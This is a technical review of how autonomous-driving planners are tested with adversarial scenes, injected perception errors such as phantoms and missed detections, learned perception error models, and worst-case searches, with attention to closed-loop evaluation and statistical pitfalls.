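Two recent experiments show how misleading a score can be when the planner's decisions do not affect what happens next in the test. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, trained two planners on dangerous scenes and tested them in NeuroNCAP. Each scene targeted one planner's weaknesses. Finding such scenes normally requires rendering video for every attempt, which they estimate would take about 4,300 GPU hours. Instead, they copied the planner's final planning stage and attached a small network that converts true positions and map data into the features this stage takes as input. This let them search for dangerous movements without rendering images. They rejected the 15% of attacks that no manoeuvre could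 avoid, and rendered only the 50 scenes they kept for each planner. The whole process took about 100 hours per planner.

Training on these scenes cut the closed-loop collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% for the planner SparseDrive, and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. Scenes aimed at SparseDrive reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate only to 30.8%.

For comparison, the team trained DiffusionDrive on 50 scenes made with Challenger's method. The planner's collision rate in the open-loop Challenger test fell from 1.67% to 0.63%, the lowest rate from any training set. But in closed-loop tests it crashed in 38.8% of runs, slightly more than before. Challenger uses the recorded drive as its training label, and that drive does not react to the misbehaving car, so the planner may have learned to hold its course.

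Xie and colleagues found a similar split between open-loop and closed-loop results when they trained UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive on different mixtures of ordinary and dangerous scenes. On the dangerous test scenes, all three planners had their fewest open-loop collisions after training on the set with the most dangerous scenes. Their best closed-loop scores in HUGSIM came from mixtures with 25% or 50% of that set. The closed-loop test had only ten scenarios, so the best mixture is uncertain.

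Seyam and colleagues also found that in 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions, it had detected the other car at least half the time. In 10% of the runs with a stationary car, it mostly failed to detect the car but avoided it anyway. This fits the idea that the planner does not simply act on its detections, though it may sometimes have avoided the car by luck.

### Virtual pedestrians in front of a real car

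In *Sim-on-Wheels*, Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023) drove a small electric car on a closed track and drew virtual people and obstacles into its live camera feed. The car reacted with its real brakes and tyres, but nobody was at risk. This test is closed-loop and avoids the simplified vehicle physics of the other suites.

The team tested two systems. One had separate stages for detection, tracking and planning, and the other was a network that had learned to brake by imitating human drivers. The share of runs that ended in a collision was:

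| Scenario | Separate stages | Imitation network |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0% | 33% |
| Vehicle running a red light | 0% | 33% |
| Jaywalker in view | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Jaywalker emerging from behind an obstruction | 96% | 58% |

A human driver who watched the same altered video on a screen crashed in 8% of the runs with hidden jaywalkers, so crashes were avoidable in most of those runs. The staged system failed partly because it had little time to react, and partly because the texture of the walls hiding the jaywalkers made its detector miss them even after they came into view. The collision rate alone cannot separate the effect of a hidden road user from that of a missed detection.

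The staged system also braked on and off for obstacles that did not exist. These phantoms were unplanned errors by an ordinary detector. The system took 53 seconds on average to reach the stationary obstacle, compared with 28 for the imitation network, though a run that never arrived counted as 100 seconds.

Drawing the virtual objects took 72 to 98 milliseconds, about a fifth of the total delay between camera and command. The staged system drove at only 2 m/s, so it travelled at most 20 centimetres during the drawing delay. At 50 km/h, it would travel up to 1.4 metres in the same time, enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

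### Separating rendering flaws from planning failures

When a planner hits a rendered car, the cause may be a flaw in the image. A missing shadow, a blurred edge or a car that changes shape between frames could cause errors in a network that would have handled a real car correctly. Flaws elsewhere in the image could have the same effect.

The basic control is to re-render the original scene without the hazard and test the planner on that as well. Any difference between the real footage and the re-rendered version comes from the renderer. The difference between the re-rendered version and the dangerous one is a better measure of the hazard's effect. Xu and colleagues tested all three, and the average collision rates were:

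| Planner | Real footage | Re-rendered, no hazard | Adv-nuSc | Adv-nuSc ÷ re-rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% | 12 |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% | 19 |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% | 7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% | 10 |

The rates on Adv-nuSc are 10 to 27 times as high as on real footage and 7 to 19 times as high as on the re-rendered scenes. The renderer accounts for some of the increase, but most of it remains. ExceptionDrive compares real images directly with edited ones and describes no such control, so the editing could have caused some of the failures it reports.

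Ljungbergh and colleagues ran the same kind of check on their 14 recordings. UniAD's planned positions were off by an average of 1.24 metres over the three-second plan with rendered images and 1.16 metres with real ones. UniAD's detection score barely changed, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413.

The control matters for training studies too, because a planner can improve just by getting used to rendered images. Xie and colleagues trained one version of each planner only on re-rendered original scenes. This alone raised UniAD's closed-loop score from 0.288 to 0.331. The best mixture with dangerous scenes raised it to 0.413, so about a third of the gain came without any dangerous scenes. Seyam and colleagues reduced this problem by training on images from one kind of renderer and testing on images from another.

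Re-rendering the original scene cannot reveal flaws in how the hazard is rendered, because the hazard is absent. It also leaves out aggressive car movements, which made Xu and colleagues' renderer slightly less consistent. NeuroNCAP's braking rule stopped for most of the stationary cars using detections from the same flawed images, which suggests that those cars were still recognisable. Shen and colleagues checked more directly by replacing a real obstacle on the track with a virtual copy in the same place. The staged system stopped safely for both, but its stopping points differed by 1.1 metres on average. A simpler check would be to insert a harmless car with the software used for the hazard, for instance parked well off the road, and see whether the planner reacts.

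### Why phantoms are harder to draw

These suites mainly insert real hazards, meaning objects that the ego vehicle can hit or rules that it can break. A fair phantom test needs an image that a careful human driver would recognise as harmless but that the network mistakes for an obstacle, such as a shadow or a reflection. Drawing a convincing car into the images and leaving it out of the collision check would not be a fair test, because even a perfect planner would brake.

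Security researchers look for such images on purpose. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, studied road markings that people see as ordinary street art but camera software mistakes for a vehicle. In CARLA, the markings fooled four widely used object detectors more than 90% of the time in the best conditions and 60–80% in worse ones.

The tests covered detectors, not planners, so they do not show how a car would respond. Shuvo and Hossain argue that the attack would force hard braking and could cause rear-end collisions. But the false vehicle appears only within about ten metres, a distance that a car travelling at 50 miles per hour covers in 0.45 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² for that long would slow the car by about six miles per hour. The danger to a car behind therefore depends on whether the planner keeps braking after the false vehicle disappears, which only a closed-loop test of the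 planner could show.

An attack is also the worst case that somebody could find, so it reveals little about how often phantoms occur in normal driving. To measure that, a tester could run the planner on ordinary footage and count how often it plans to brake for no reason. Re-rendered footage is less suitable because the renderer's flaws may cause phantoms.

Testers could also try phantoms on the planner copy that Seyam and colleagues built. It takes in a list of road users, so a tester could add a false one without rendering it. Its builders used it only to search for real hazards, and it missed nearly half of the collisions that the full planners had on ordinary footage. At best, it could help testers choose which phantoms are worth rendering.

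## Injecting phantoms, missed detections and other errors by rule

A simulator holds the true position of every road user, so a tester can control exactly which errors reach the planner. Engineers call this error injection. The simplest way to do it is to write rules that, for example, delete the nearest car for half a second or add a stopped car 30 metres ahead.

### The procedure

The injection code sits between the simulator and the planner. In each cycle of the simulation, the tester's software has to:

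1. Read the true position, size, speed and class of every road user.
2. Remove those that the ego vehicle's sensors could not see, because they are out of range or behind something.
3. Apply the error by adding an entry, deleting one, changing its position, speed or class, or holding back the whole list for a set time.
4. Pass the altered list to the planner and move the ego vehicle according to its plan.
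5. Check for collisions using the true positions.

A tester has to apply the view limits before injecting the error. If the tester deleted a van first and applied the view limits afterwards, a pedestrian behind the van would appear in the list, even though the van still blocks the sensors.

Because of the last step, the ego vehicle can drive through a phantom unharmed but still crash into a car that the tester has deleted from the list. For the same reason, a rear-end collision caused by braking for a phantom counts as a real collision.

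Many learned planners use each road user's movement over the past second or two as well as its current position. When testing these planners, the tester has to alter the movement history too. A phantom that moves four metres between two history entries but has a listed speed of zero is not a realistic error, and the planner's response to it would be hard to interpret.

The comparison runs should include ordinary sensor noise, because no real vehicle gets a perfect list of objects. Nascimento and colleagues kept their noise model on in every run, with or without an injected error. They also point out that some earlier error models work by disturbing real objects, so they can delete or move a car but cannot create a phantom.

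### Place, speed, class and confidence

A phantom matters only if it affects the plan, so testers should choose its position first. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, tested a braking controller that considers only objects overlapping a strip 2.4 metres wide along its path. They ran a detector on 3,376 frames of real driving, first at low and then at high image resolution. The change in resolution affected how well the controller braked in only 273 frames, or 8%. A tester who scatters phantoms at random may likewise find that most have no effect.

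One of those 273 frames shows that a real object can have the same effect as a phantom if its position is estimated wrongly. At high resolution, the detector found a bus that it had missed before. The bus was outside the vehicle's path, but the position estimated from the image put it inside, and the controller braked hard.

A phantom's speed affects how close it must be to trigger emergency braking. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) used an emergency brake that triggers when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds. In a vehicle travelling at 54 km/h (15 m/s), a stationary phantom would trigger this brake once it was within 18 metres. If the phantom moved ahead of the vehicle at 10 m/s, that distance would shrink to six metres, and at 15 m/s the phantom would never trigger the brake.

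An object's class affects how the planner forecasts its motion. A planner may predict that a phantom pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road, but that a phantom parked car will stay where it is.

Detectors also give each object a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Many systems discard everything below a cut-off (0.25 in Cong and Luong) and pass the rest to the planner without the score. If the planner receives the score, the tester has to choose one for the phantom. A phantom with a score as high as a real car's is a much harsher test than one with a low score.

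### How long a phantom lasts

A phantom's lifetime is easy to get wrong because many vehicles have a filter that ignores an object until it has stayed in the list for a short time. If the filter requires 0.3 seconds without a break, and the simulator has the 14.5-millisecond cycle that Nascimento and colleagues report, the phantom has to last at least 21 cycles.

If the tester draws the phantom afresh in every cycle, with a probability of 5%, the chance of 21 successes in a row is

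0.05²¹ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁸

A 30-second run has about 2,070 cycles and so roughly 2,000 chances to start such a streak, but the probability that even one succeeds is only about 10⁻²⁴. Most of these phantoms last a single cycle. Even with a probability of 50% per cycle, only about one run in 2,000 would contain a phantom that passes the filter. The planner would hardly ever receive a phantom, so it would look immune to them.

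To make phantoms last, the tester needs two probabilities: a, the chance that an absent phantom appears in the next cycle, and b, the chance that a present one disappears. The phantom then has

average lifetime = 14.5 ms / b

share of time present = a / (a + b)

With b = 0.029 and a = 0.0015, the phantom lasts half a second on average and is present 5% of the time, the same share as before. But the chance that it lasts at least 21 cycles is (1 − b)²⁰, or about 55%. A 30-second run would contain about three phantoms on average, and more than half of them would pass the filter.

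Testers should set the duration of injected errors in seconds rather than frames. A filter that requires an object to appear in three consecutive frames takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds if the detector produces ten lists a second, but only about 0.04 seconds in a simulator with a 14.5-millisecond cycle. At that rate, a phantom generated independently in each frame with 5% probability would pass the filter in about one in five 30-second runs.

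Ganiuly and colleagues varied the duration of errors in tests of emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. On a simulated highway, phantoms triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. In 72.6% of those cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring a detection in three consecutive frames before braking cut false emergency stops by 63.7%.

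Duration mattered for missed detections too. When the car in front vanished from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the car as a new object when it reappeared and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. Objects that repeatedly disappeared from the list and returned caused on-off braking in 52.4% of runs, so even brief errors can do harm when there is no filter.

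These percentages are best taken as an illustration, because the paper names neither the simulator nor the frame rate, and its results for the error-free runs are hard to reconcile. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of those runs, yet the lowest time to collision was 1.6 seconds, above the 1.2-second trigger. Errors in the perceived distance might explain this, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

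A filter also delays the response to real objects. At 54 km/h, a vehicle covers 4.5 metres in 0.3 seconds. A filter tested against phantoms should therefore also be tested in scenes where a real hazard appears late. Ganiuly and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they made the vehicle slow down whenever detections became unstable. Collisions after missed detections fell from 27.3% to 9.4% of highway runs, but journeys took 6.8% longer.

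Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, apply the same on-off idea to missed detections, but analyse it mathematically rather than by simulation alone. In their model, a Markov chain (a random process that switches between a few states) determines whether a measurement is available, and random noise disturbs the measurements that do arrive. For a simplified vehicle and controller, they derive a condition that keeps the average squared error, for example in following distance, below a fixed limit. Roughly, the error may grow while the car in front goes undetected, as long as detection returns soon enough. Because the limit applies to the average, it cannot rule out a crash during one unusually long gap in detection. The model does not include phantoms.

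### The junction experiment

Nascimento and colleagues injected errors on a much larger scale in the junction experiment described at the start of this report. The ego vehicle started 250 metres from the junction, and the crossing cars started from rest about 270 metres away.

The team tested six types of error with 20 settings in all, such as different angles for the rotated camera. They ran each setting at five probabilities (1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%) and in two forms, for a total of 200 error conditions plus a baseline without injected errors. Each error condition had about 50 runs, and the whole experiment had 18,356 runs.

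For an intermittent error, the software uses the probability to make a new draw in every cycle, whereas for a permanent error it makes a single draw at the start. If the permanent error activates, it lasts until the end of the run. Otherwise, the run has no injected error.

The table gives the collision odds relative to the baseline and the change in minimum distance, which is how close the ego vehicle came to the nearest crossing car. The minimum distance averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline.

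| Error | Rule | Collision odds | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One of the first three cars disappears | 5.20 | −1.42 m |
| Blind region | Cars in a slice of 40°, 50° or 60° on the left disappear | 4.92 | −1.85 m |
| Rotated camera | Positions turn by 5°, 10°, 20° or 25°, left or right | 2.52 | −1.72 m |
| Phantom | A car that does not exist joins the list | 2.23 | −1.60 m |
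| Delay | The list arrives 20 or 40 cycles late | 1.81 | −1.11 m |
| Wrong distance | Every car's distance changes by the same random percentage, up to 100% either way | 1.46 (not significant) | −1.52 m |

These averages combine settings with very different effects. Turning the camera 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while no turn to the left had a clear effect. The team attributes this to the junction's layout and the direction of traffic. The longer delay tripled the odds of a collision, while the shorter one had no clear effect.

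Errors involving the first crossing car multiplied the odds by 6.09, and those involving the second by 5.00. Errors involving the third car seemed to help, cutting the odds to 0.24 times the baseline. But these three figures pool phantoms with missed detections, so they don't separate the effects of the two. A phantom third car might have made the ego vehicle wait, while deleting the real third car might have made no difference because the ego vehicle crossed at another time.

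Permanent errors multiplied the odds of a crash by 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34. The figure for permanent errors probably understates their danger. The five injection probabilities average 18.2%, so about four in five "permanent" runs had no injected error. If those runs crashed as often as the baseline, about 1% of the time, the runs with an error must have crashed roughly 15–20% of the time.

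The figure for intermittent errors depends on how the vehicle handles brief changes in its list. The team describes no filter for these changes and leaves temporal filtering for future work. A 0.3-second filter would have removed nearly all the intermittent phantoms before they reached the planner.

The planner's gap-finding logic is also very simple. Nascimento and colleagues chose it so that they could trace each effect to its cause. They warn that the effect sizes apply only to this junction and planner.

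### A problem with the distance results

If injected errors cause harm, more errors should cause more harm. The collision results follow this pattern, but the distance results don't:

| Error probability | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision odds | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.36 | 3.47 | 8.53 |
| Minimum distance | −1.62 m | −1.57 m | −1.55 m | −1.52 m | −1.77 m |

At a 1% injection rate, the ego vehicle came 1.62 metres closer to other cars than in the baseline, almost the same change as at 50%. Yet about 99% of the permanent runs at the 1% rate had no injected error.

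These figures combine permanent and intermittent errors, but intermittent errors do not explain the drop. Permanent runs lost 1.73 metres on average, compared with 1.48 metres for intermittent runs. Some permanent runs without an error must also have lost distance, because losing the full 8.62 metres in each of the 18.2% with an error would have lowered the average by only 1.57 metres.

This suggests that the runs with the injection module switched on differed from the baseline in some way other than the errors. Nascimento and colleagues do not draw this inference, which is based on their published averages. They report that their hypothesis about probability and distance was "not supported", and recommend that future studies record how many errors activate, particularly for permanent errors with a low probability. They tentatively suggest that collisions were slightly rarer at 1% than in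 the baseline because small errors make the planner more cautious, but that cannot explain a change in runs that had no injected error.

The cause is unknown. The injection code might have slowed the simulation cycle, for example, or the two groups of runs might have used slightly different versions of the software. The team did not save the random seeds, the starting numbers that let a tester repeat a run exactly, so nobody can replay the runs with and without the injected errors.

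The distance comparisons with the baseline are therefore unreliable. The collision results seem more reliable, because the odds of a collision at 1% and 5% were not significantly different from the baseline. Other differences between the groups do not seem to have caused many extra crashes, though they could have prevented some.

Comparing only the runs with the module switched on is safer still, because any hidden difference probably affected all of them. Among these runs, the odds of a collision were about 13 times as high at 50% as at 1%, and 2.3 times as high with missed detections as with phantoms.

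A control run with the injection code on and the error probability set to zero would have settled the matter, because any difference from the baseline must come from the software. Saving the seeds would also let the tester run each scene with and without the error and see exactly what the error changed.

### Training a planner with phantoms

Testers can also use injected phantoms to train a planner. *Driving Through Ghosts* (Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues, 2020) did this for a network that learned by imitating an expert driver. Phantoms make imitation difficult because the expert knows the true scene and drives straight through them. The network therefore sees the expert stop for a car in the list in some examples and drive through one in others.

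To solve this, the team gave the planner a grid showing the road from above, in which each cell's value reflected how confident the detector was that an object was there. While training the network in the CARLA simulator, the team added phantoms near the ego vehicle with a probability of 10%. Phantoms usually got low confidence scores and real objects high ones, so the network could learn when the expert would ignore an object.

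In the tests, each phantom typically lasted two or three frames. The main results were:

| Planner | Phantoms in the test | Average speed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on perfect lists | No | 4.2 m/s | 0% |
| Trained on perfect lists | Yes | 3.2 m/s | 0% |
| Trained on perfect lists, with a confidence cut-off | Yes | 4.0 m/s | 5% |
| Trained with phantoms and confidence | Yes | 4.2 m/s | 5% |

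Phantoms slowed the ordinary planner by about a quarter, and the confidence scores restored the lost speed. When the team changed the typical scores so that they no longer matched those used in training, the new planner kept its speed of 4.2 m/s. The planner with a cut-off slowed to 3.9 m/s.

The safety results are much weaker. Every success rate in the study is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 runs per setting, so a 5% collision rate would mean two crashes. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that the collision figures have little statistical significance. Still, when phantoms were present, only the planner that treated them all as real avoided every collision. A planner that learns to ignore faint objects may also ignore a real pedestrian detected with low confidence.

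The study largely set that danger aside by assuming that the detector reports every important object, even if it also reports more phantoms. The team also tested both planners in the simulator with a lidar detector. The new planner crashed in 5% of runs and the planner with a cut-off in 10%. With a higher-resolution lidar, both crashed in 5%.

Later researchers have passed other kinds of uncertainty to the planner. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) studies uncertainty about the class of detected objects. In closed-loop nuPlan tests with reactive traffic and eight-second forecasts, a planner that took account of this uncertainty scored 0.79 out of 1. The same kind of planner scored 0.55 with forecasts from Trajectron++, a widely used forecasting network, and 0.72 with a simple constant-motion forecast. With three-second forecasts, the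 planner that used class uncertainty scored 0.72 and the one that used constant motion scored 0.70, a difference well within the margin of error.

Other recent work uses a real detector's errors instead of invented ones. Cong and Luong fed camera detections from 1,440 moments in nuPlan recordings to two planners, PDM-Closed and the Intelligent Driver Model, in open loop. Across all their datasets and planners, when a higher image resolution changed the quality of the decision, it made the decision worse in 34–62% of cases, partly because a detector that finds more real objects can also report more false ones. Learned error models, which the next section covers, are meant to imitate such errors without running the detector.

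### Why random noise is an easier test

Many studies test robustness by adding Gaussian noise, small random errors that follow a bell curve, to the planner's input. A recent example is Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, who built a planner that looks up driving rules written by a language model. They tested it in highway-env and compared it with Plan-R1, the strongest of the planners they tested it against. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5%, 5% or 10% of each measurement's normal variation. In a separate test, they dropped 5% of frames. The share of highway runs with a collision was:

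| Test | REINS | Plan-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 5.67% | 12.83% |
| 2.5% noise | 5.92% | 13.71% |
| 5% noise | 6.51% | 15.42% |
| 10% noise | 8.14% | 19.87% |
| 5% of frames dropped | 6.88% | 16.50% |

REINS handled the noise better than Plan-R1 at every level. At 10% noise, its collision rate was 44% higher than without noise, compared with 55% higher for Plan-R1. But Gaussian noise, like the noise nuPlan's developers tried, only makes measurements less accurate, so it cannot test a planner on phantoms or missed detections. Cui and colleagues say their tests do not cover hidden objects, tracking mistakes or map errors.

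Noise that is independent from one step to the next also tends to cancel out. A planner may overestimate a gap, then underestimate it a fifth of a second later. But many real faults, such as a rotated camera, push the measurements in the same direction every time. Canevaro and colleagues compared the two patterns, though in the ego vehicle's motion rather than its perception. Drifting errors lowered the scores of two of their planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, by about ten points more than independent noise did.

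Dropping frames comes closer to a missed detection, but most of the gaps are short. REINS runs at five steps a second, so one dropped frame leaves the planner without new data for about 0.2 seconds. If the drops are independent, two in a row would occur in about one in five 20-second runs, and three in a row in about one in a hundred. A tester could drop the same number of frames in blocks of half a second or longer, and delete one car at a time instead of the whole frame.

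## Learning realistic errors and searching for the worst plausible ones

A tester who injects errors by rule must decide how often each error occurs and which errors occur together. The second choice is easy to overlook but can greatly change the estimated danger. If the tester draws errors independently for each image, long gaps in detection and long-lasting phantoms are extremely rare. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) consider a detector that misses a car in 1% of images and processes 20 images a second. They give the chance of missing the car for a full second, if errors are independent, as 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

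Now suppose one car in 1,000 has an unusual shape or colour, and the detector misses such cars in 90% of images. The average miss rate hardly changes, but the chance of 20 misses in a row rises to 0.001 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1 in 8,000.

Real detectors are more like the second example, because the causes of their errors persist. A distant car covers few camera pixels and returns few laser points, so a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again. A partly hidden pedestrian is also easier to miss. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) describes two more patterns. Camera-based detectors often report one car twice, at different distances along the same line of sight, because depth is hard to judge from an image. The extra car is a phantom. Errors also occur in groups, for example when a detector gets the headings of a whole row of parked cars wrong.

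### From hand-made models to learned ones

A perception error model is a probability distribution over object lists, given the true scene. The tester feeds in the true scene and draws a flawed list at random, with errors that should be about as frequent, large and clustered as the real detector's. The model replaces both the sensors and the perception software, so the simulator doesn't need to render images. Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that realistic images are unnecessary as long as the simulated perception fails in the same situations as the real one.

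*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model of perception errors with three parts. The first describes the errors and how they change over time. The second divides the area around the vehicle into zones, because each sensor covers a different area and performs worse with distance. The third covers conditions such as fog and darkness.

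They tested hand-made models of this kind on Apollo, an open-source driving system. In one test, the ego vehicle followed a car that kept vanishing from the object list. The success rate rose with the share of time the car was in the list, but only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps mattered much more. Even when the car was missing much of the time, the ego vehicle could avoid a crash if each gap was short.

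In another test, the system detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but often treated them as a new person. Without a continuous track, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict the collision or brake. The team compares this to a fatal crash in March 2018, in which a self-driving test vehicle hit a jaywalking pedestrian. Apollo also failed when a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, even with a perfect object list, so that failure came from the planner.

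The next step was to fit the models to data. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (*PEM*, 2023) did this with Apollo's perception software and nuScenes recordings, and used the results to compare cameras, lidar and the two combined. Innes and Ramamoorthy trained a small neural network to predict whether a detector would find a car from the car's class, position and heading, and how much of it was hidden.

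Many of these models only alter the entries for real objects, so they cannot create phantoms. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* that a planner will therefore never brake hard for a false detection in these tests.

In Cong and Luong's nuPlan test, changing the image resolution affected the safety of PDM-Closed's plan at 45 of the 1,440 moments. When they removed every detection that did not match a labelled object, the change affected safety at only six. A model that can only delete objects would therefore have missed most of the cases in which the resolution change affected safety, although some of the unmatched detections may have been real objects in the wrong place.

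Wong and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing the true scene as a map from above, including the areas hidden from the sensors. Their network proposes a box and a confidence score at every point on the map, so it can put an object where none exists. But it always gives the same output for the same scene, so a tester who wants to explore different errors the detector might make needs a model that can produce many outputs for one scene.

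### How EMPERROR generates errors

EMPERROR can output nonexistent objects and can produce different lists of detections for the same scene. It uses a transformer, a network in which each element can draw on information from all the others. The elements here are queries, sets of numbers that each represent one possible detection.

Some queries start from a real object's true position, size, speed and class, and each can become an accurate detection, a distorted one or a miss. Another 128 queries start from no object and learn during training where the detector tends to report things that are not there. All the queries exchange information with each other and with a map, which lets the model produce duplicate detections and give similar errors to parked cars in the same row.

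The randomness comes from a latent variable, a set of 32 hidden numbers for each query that determines the error pattern. For each scene, the model calculates a mean and standard deviation for each number. Setting every number to its mean produces typical errors, while drawing the numbers at random produces a different plausible list each time.

To train the model, Hanselmann and colleagues ran a real detector on nuScenes recordings and paired its output with the true scenes. During training, a second part of the network receives the detector's output and computes which hidden numbers would reproduce it. The main part must predict the range of those numbers from the true scene and map alone, because a simulation has no detector output.

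The team compared EMPERROR with simpler models that alter each real object separately, using each to imitate three camera-based detectors (DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR). One measure was the gap between a model's precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and the real detector's. EMPERROR's gap was 15% to 32% smaller than the best simpler model's, depending on the detector.

Most of this advantage seems to come from phantoms. For DETR3D, the precision gap was 0.038 with EMPERROR and 0.052 with the best simpler model. EMPERROR's gap grew to 0.051 when the team removed its queries for false positives. EMPERROR also reproduced errors in position and speed better than the simpler models, but had no clear advantage for errors in heading.

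### Searching for a collision within plausible limits

Random draws mostly produce ordinary errors, which a decent planner can handle. Hanselmann and colleagues therefore searched for harmful ones:

1. Set every hidden number to its mean.
2. Generate the object list, pass it to the planner, and measure how close the planned path comes to the nearest real road user.
3. Adjust the hidden numbers slightly to bring the path closer, with a penalty for unlikely values.
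4. If a number is more than κ standard deviations from its mean, move it back to that limit.
5. Stop if the path hits something. Otherwise, repeat from step 2, up to 100 times.

The search makes up to five attempts per scene, each aimed at a different road user. Step 3 uses calculus to find the best adjustment, so the method needs a planner made of smooth mathematical functions, such as a neural network. It would not work directly on a rule-based planner like PDM-Closed.

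The planner in the test was a simple network that imitates human drivers, trained separately for each detector. The share of scenes in which its plan led to a collision was:

| Detector | Real detector's output | Typical modelled errors | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

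With BEVFormer, the search raised the collision rate by 85%, from 3.36% to 6.20%. But even at κ = 3, it found no collision in nearly 94% of scenes.

The test was open loop, covered only three seconds and used one prototype planner. Each plan came from a single object list, so how long an error lasted had no effect on the plan. The errors mainly affected the ego vehicle's speed, and some made the planner brake suddenly.

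The limit κ is also looser than it sounds, because EMPERROR applies it separately to each of thousands of hidden numbers. A single normally distributed number stays within three standard deviations of its mean 99.7% of the time, but a combination in which many are near their limits can be extremely rare. For example, the chance that ten particular numbers are all more than two standard deviations above their means is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

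Hanselmann and colleagues checked whether the harmful errors were plausible by comparing those that caused collisions at κ = 3 with DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings. The harmful errors were of similar size or smaller. This rules out absurdly large errors, but it does not establish how often a real detector would make the harmful errors in that particular combination.

### High perception scores and failed plans

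Small errors can do a lot of harm at the wrong moment. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for errors that cause a crash but still score highly on standard perception metrics. Their method only needs to run the planner, so it also works on rule-based planners. They tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios, such as overtaking a parked car and turning left across oncoming traffic. The ego vehicle carried out its plans while the other cars followed fixed movements.

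The search starts by deleting one car from the detections for the whole run. If this causes a crash, the search finds the shortest gap in detection that still causes one. It then restores more and more of the missing detections, adding small errors in position and heading, and keeps a change only if the perception score rises and the crash still happens.

In the left turn, the first stage left 48 missed detections. The second stage reduced these to one, and its 389 successful detections were off by an average of six centimetres and about two degrees. The ego vehicle still crashed. Perception scored 0.98 out of 1 on the nuScenes detection score, which combines detection accuracy with errors in position, size, heading and speed. The score is an average over all cars and moments, so a few errors just before a collision hardly affect it.

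Most of the failures scored higher than 99% of the nuScenes results from BEVFusion, the real detector in the study. This comparison is a little unfair to the detector, because the search usually left every car not involved in the crash perfectly detected. On real roads, a detector also loses points on distant and half-hidden cars that don't matter to the planner.

Rating each error by the manoeuvre it would require can make perception scores more useful. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) rate a phantom by how much speed the vehicle would lose and a missed object by how hard it would have to brake. On two datasets of real driving, they found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for concern. They recommend using these ratings to choose which errors to study, not to replace closed-loop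 tests.

### The worst plausible error and the expected failure rate

Sadeghi and colleagues also trained an error model on BEVFusion's output. According to this model, the harmful errors were in the top 5% by likelihood compared with the detector's real errors. Yet the team had adjusted the driving system until 100 random draws from the model caused no crashes in any scenario.

Both results can be true because a high likelihood for one exact error pattern does not mean the pattern is common. Heights near the average are the most common, but almost nobody is within a thousandth of a millimetre of the average. The probability of a crash depends on how many harmful patterns there are as well as how likely each one is. The harmful patterns in this study seem to be isolated. Most of the crashes disappeared when the team changed the patterns slightly at random, while the perception scores stayed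 high. Nobody can list every harmful pattern, so Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate the total probability of a crash, and they stress that they could not show it was acceptably low. A hundred runs without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of up to about 3%.

The two kinds of test therefore answer separate questions. A search for the worst plausible error asks whether any error within a set limit can cause a crash. The expected failure rate is the probability of a crash when errors occur as often as they do in the detector:

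failure rate = sum over all error patterns of (probability of the pattern × 1 if it causes a crash, 0 if not)

EMPERROR's 6.20% is the share of scenes in which the search found a harmful error, not the chance of a collision. A tester can use such a search to find weaknesses to fix even when the error model's probabilities are doubtful. Estimating a failure rate requires trustworthy probabilities, and even then the rate applies only to the simulated scenes, so the tester still has to relate it to real roads.

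### Estimating the probability of rare crashes

Running the simulator with random errors and counting the crashes works badly when crashes are rare. Innes and Ramamoorthy used importance sampling instead, which means making errors more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. If the real chance of a miss is 1% and the tester raises it to 50%, each miss counts for 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The weight of a run is the product of these ratios over all its steps, and the estimated crash probability is

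(sum of the weights of the runs that crashed) / (number of runs)

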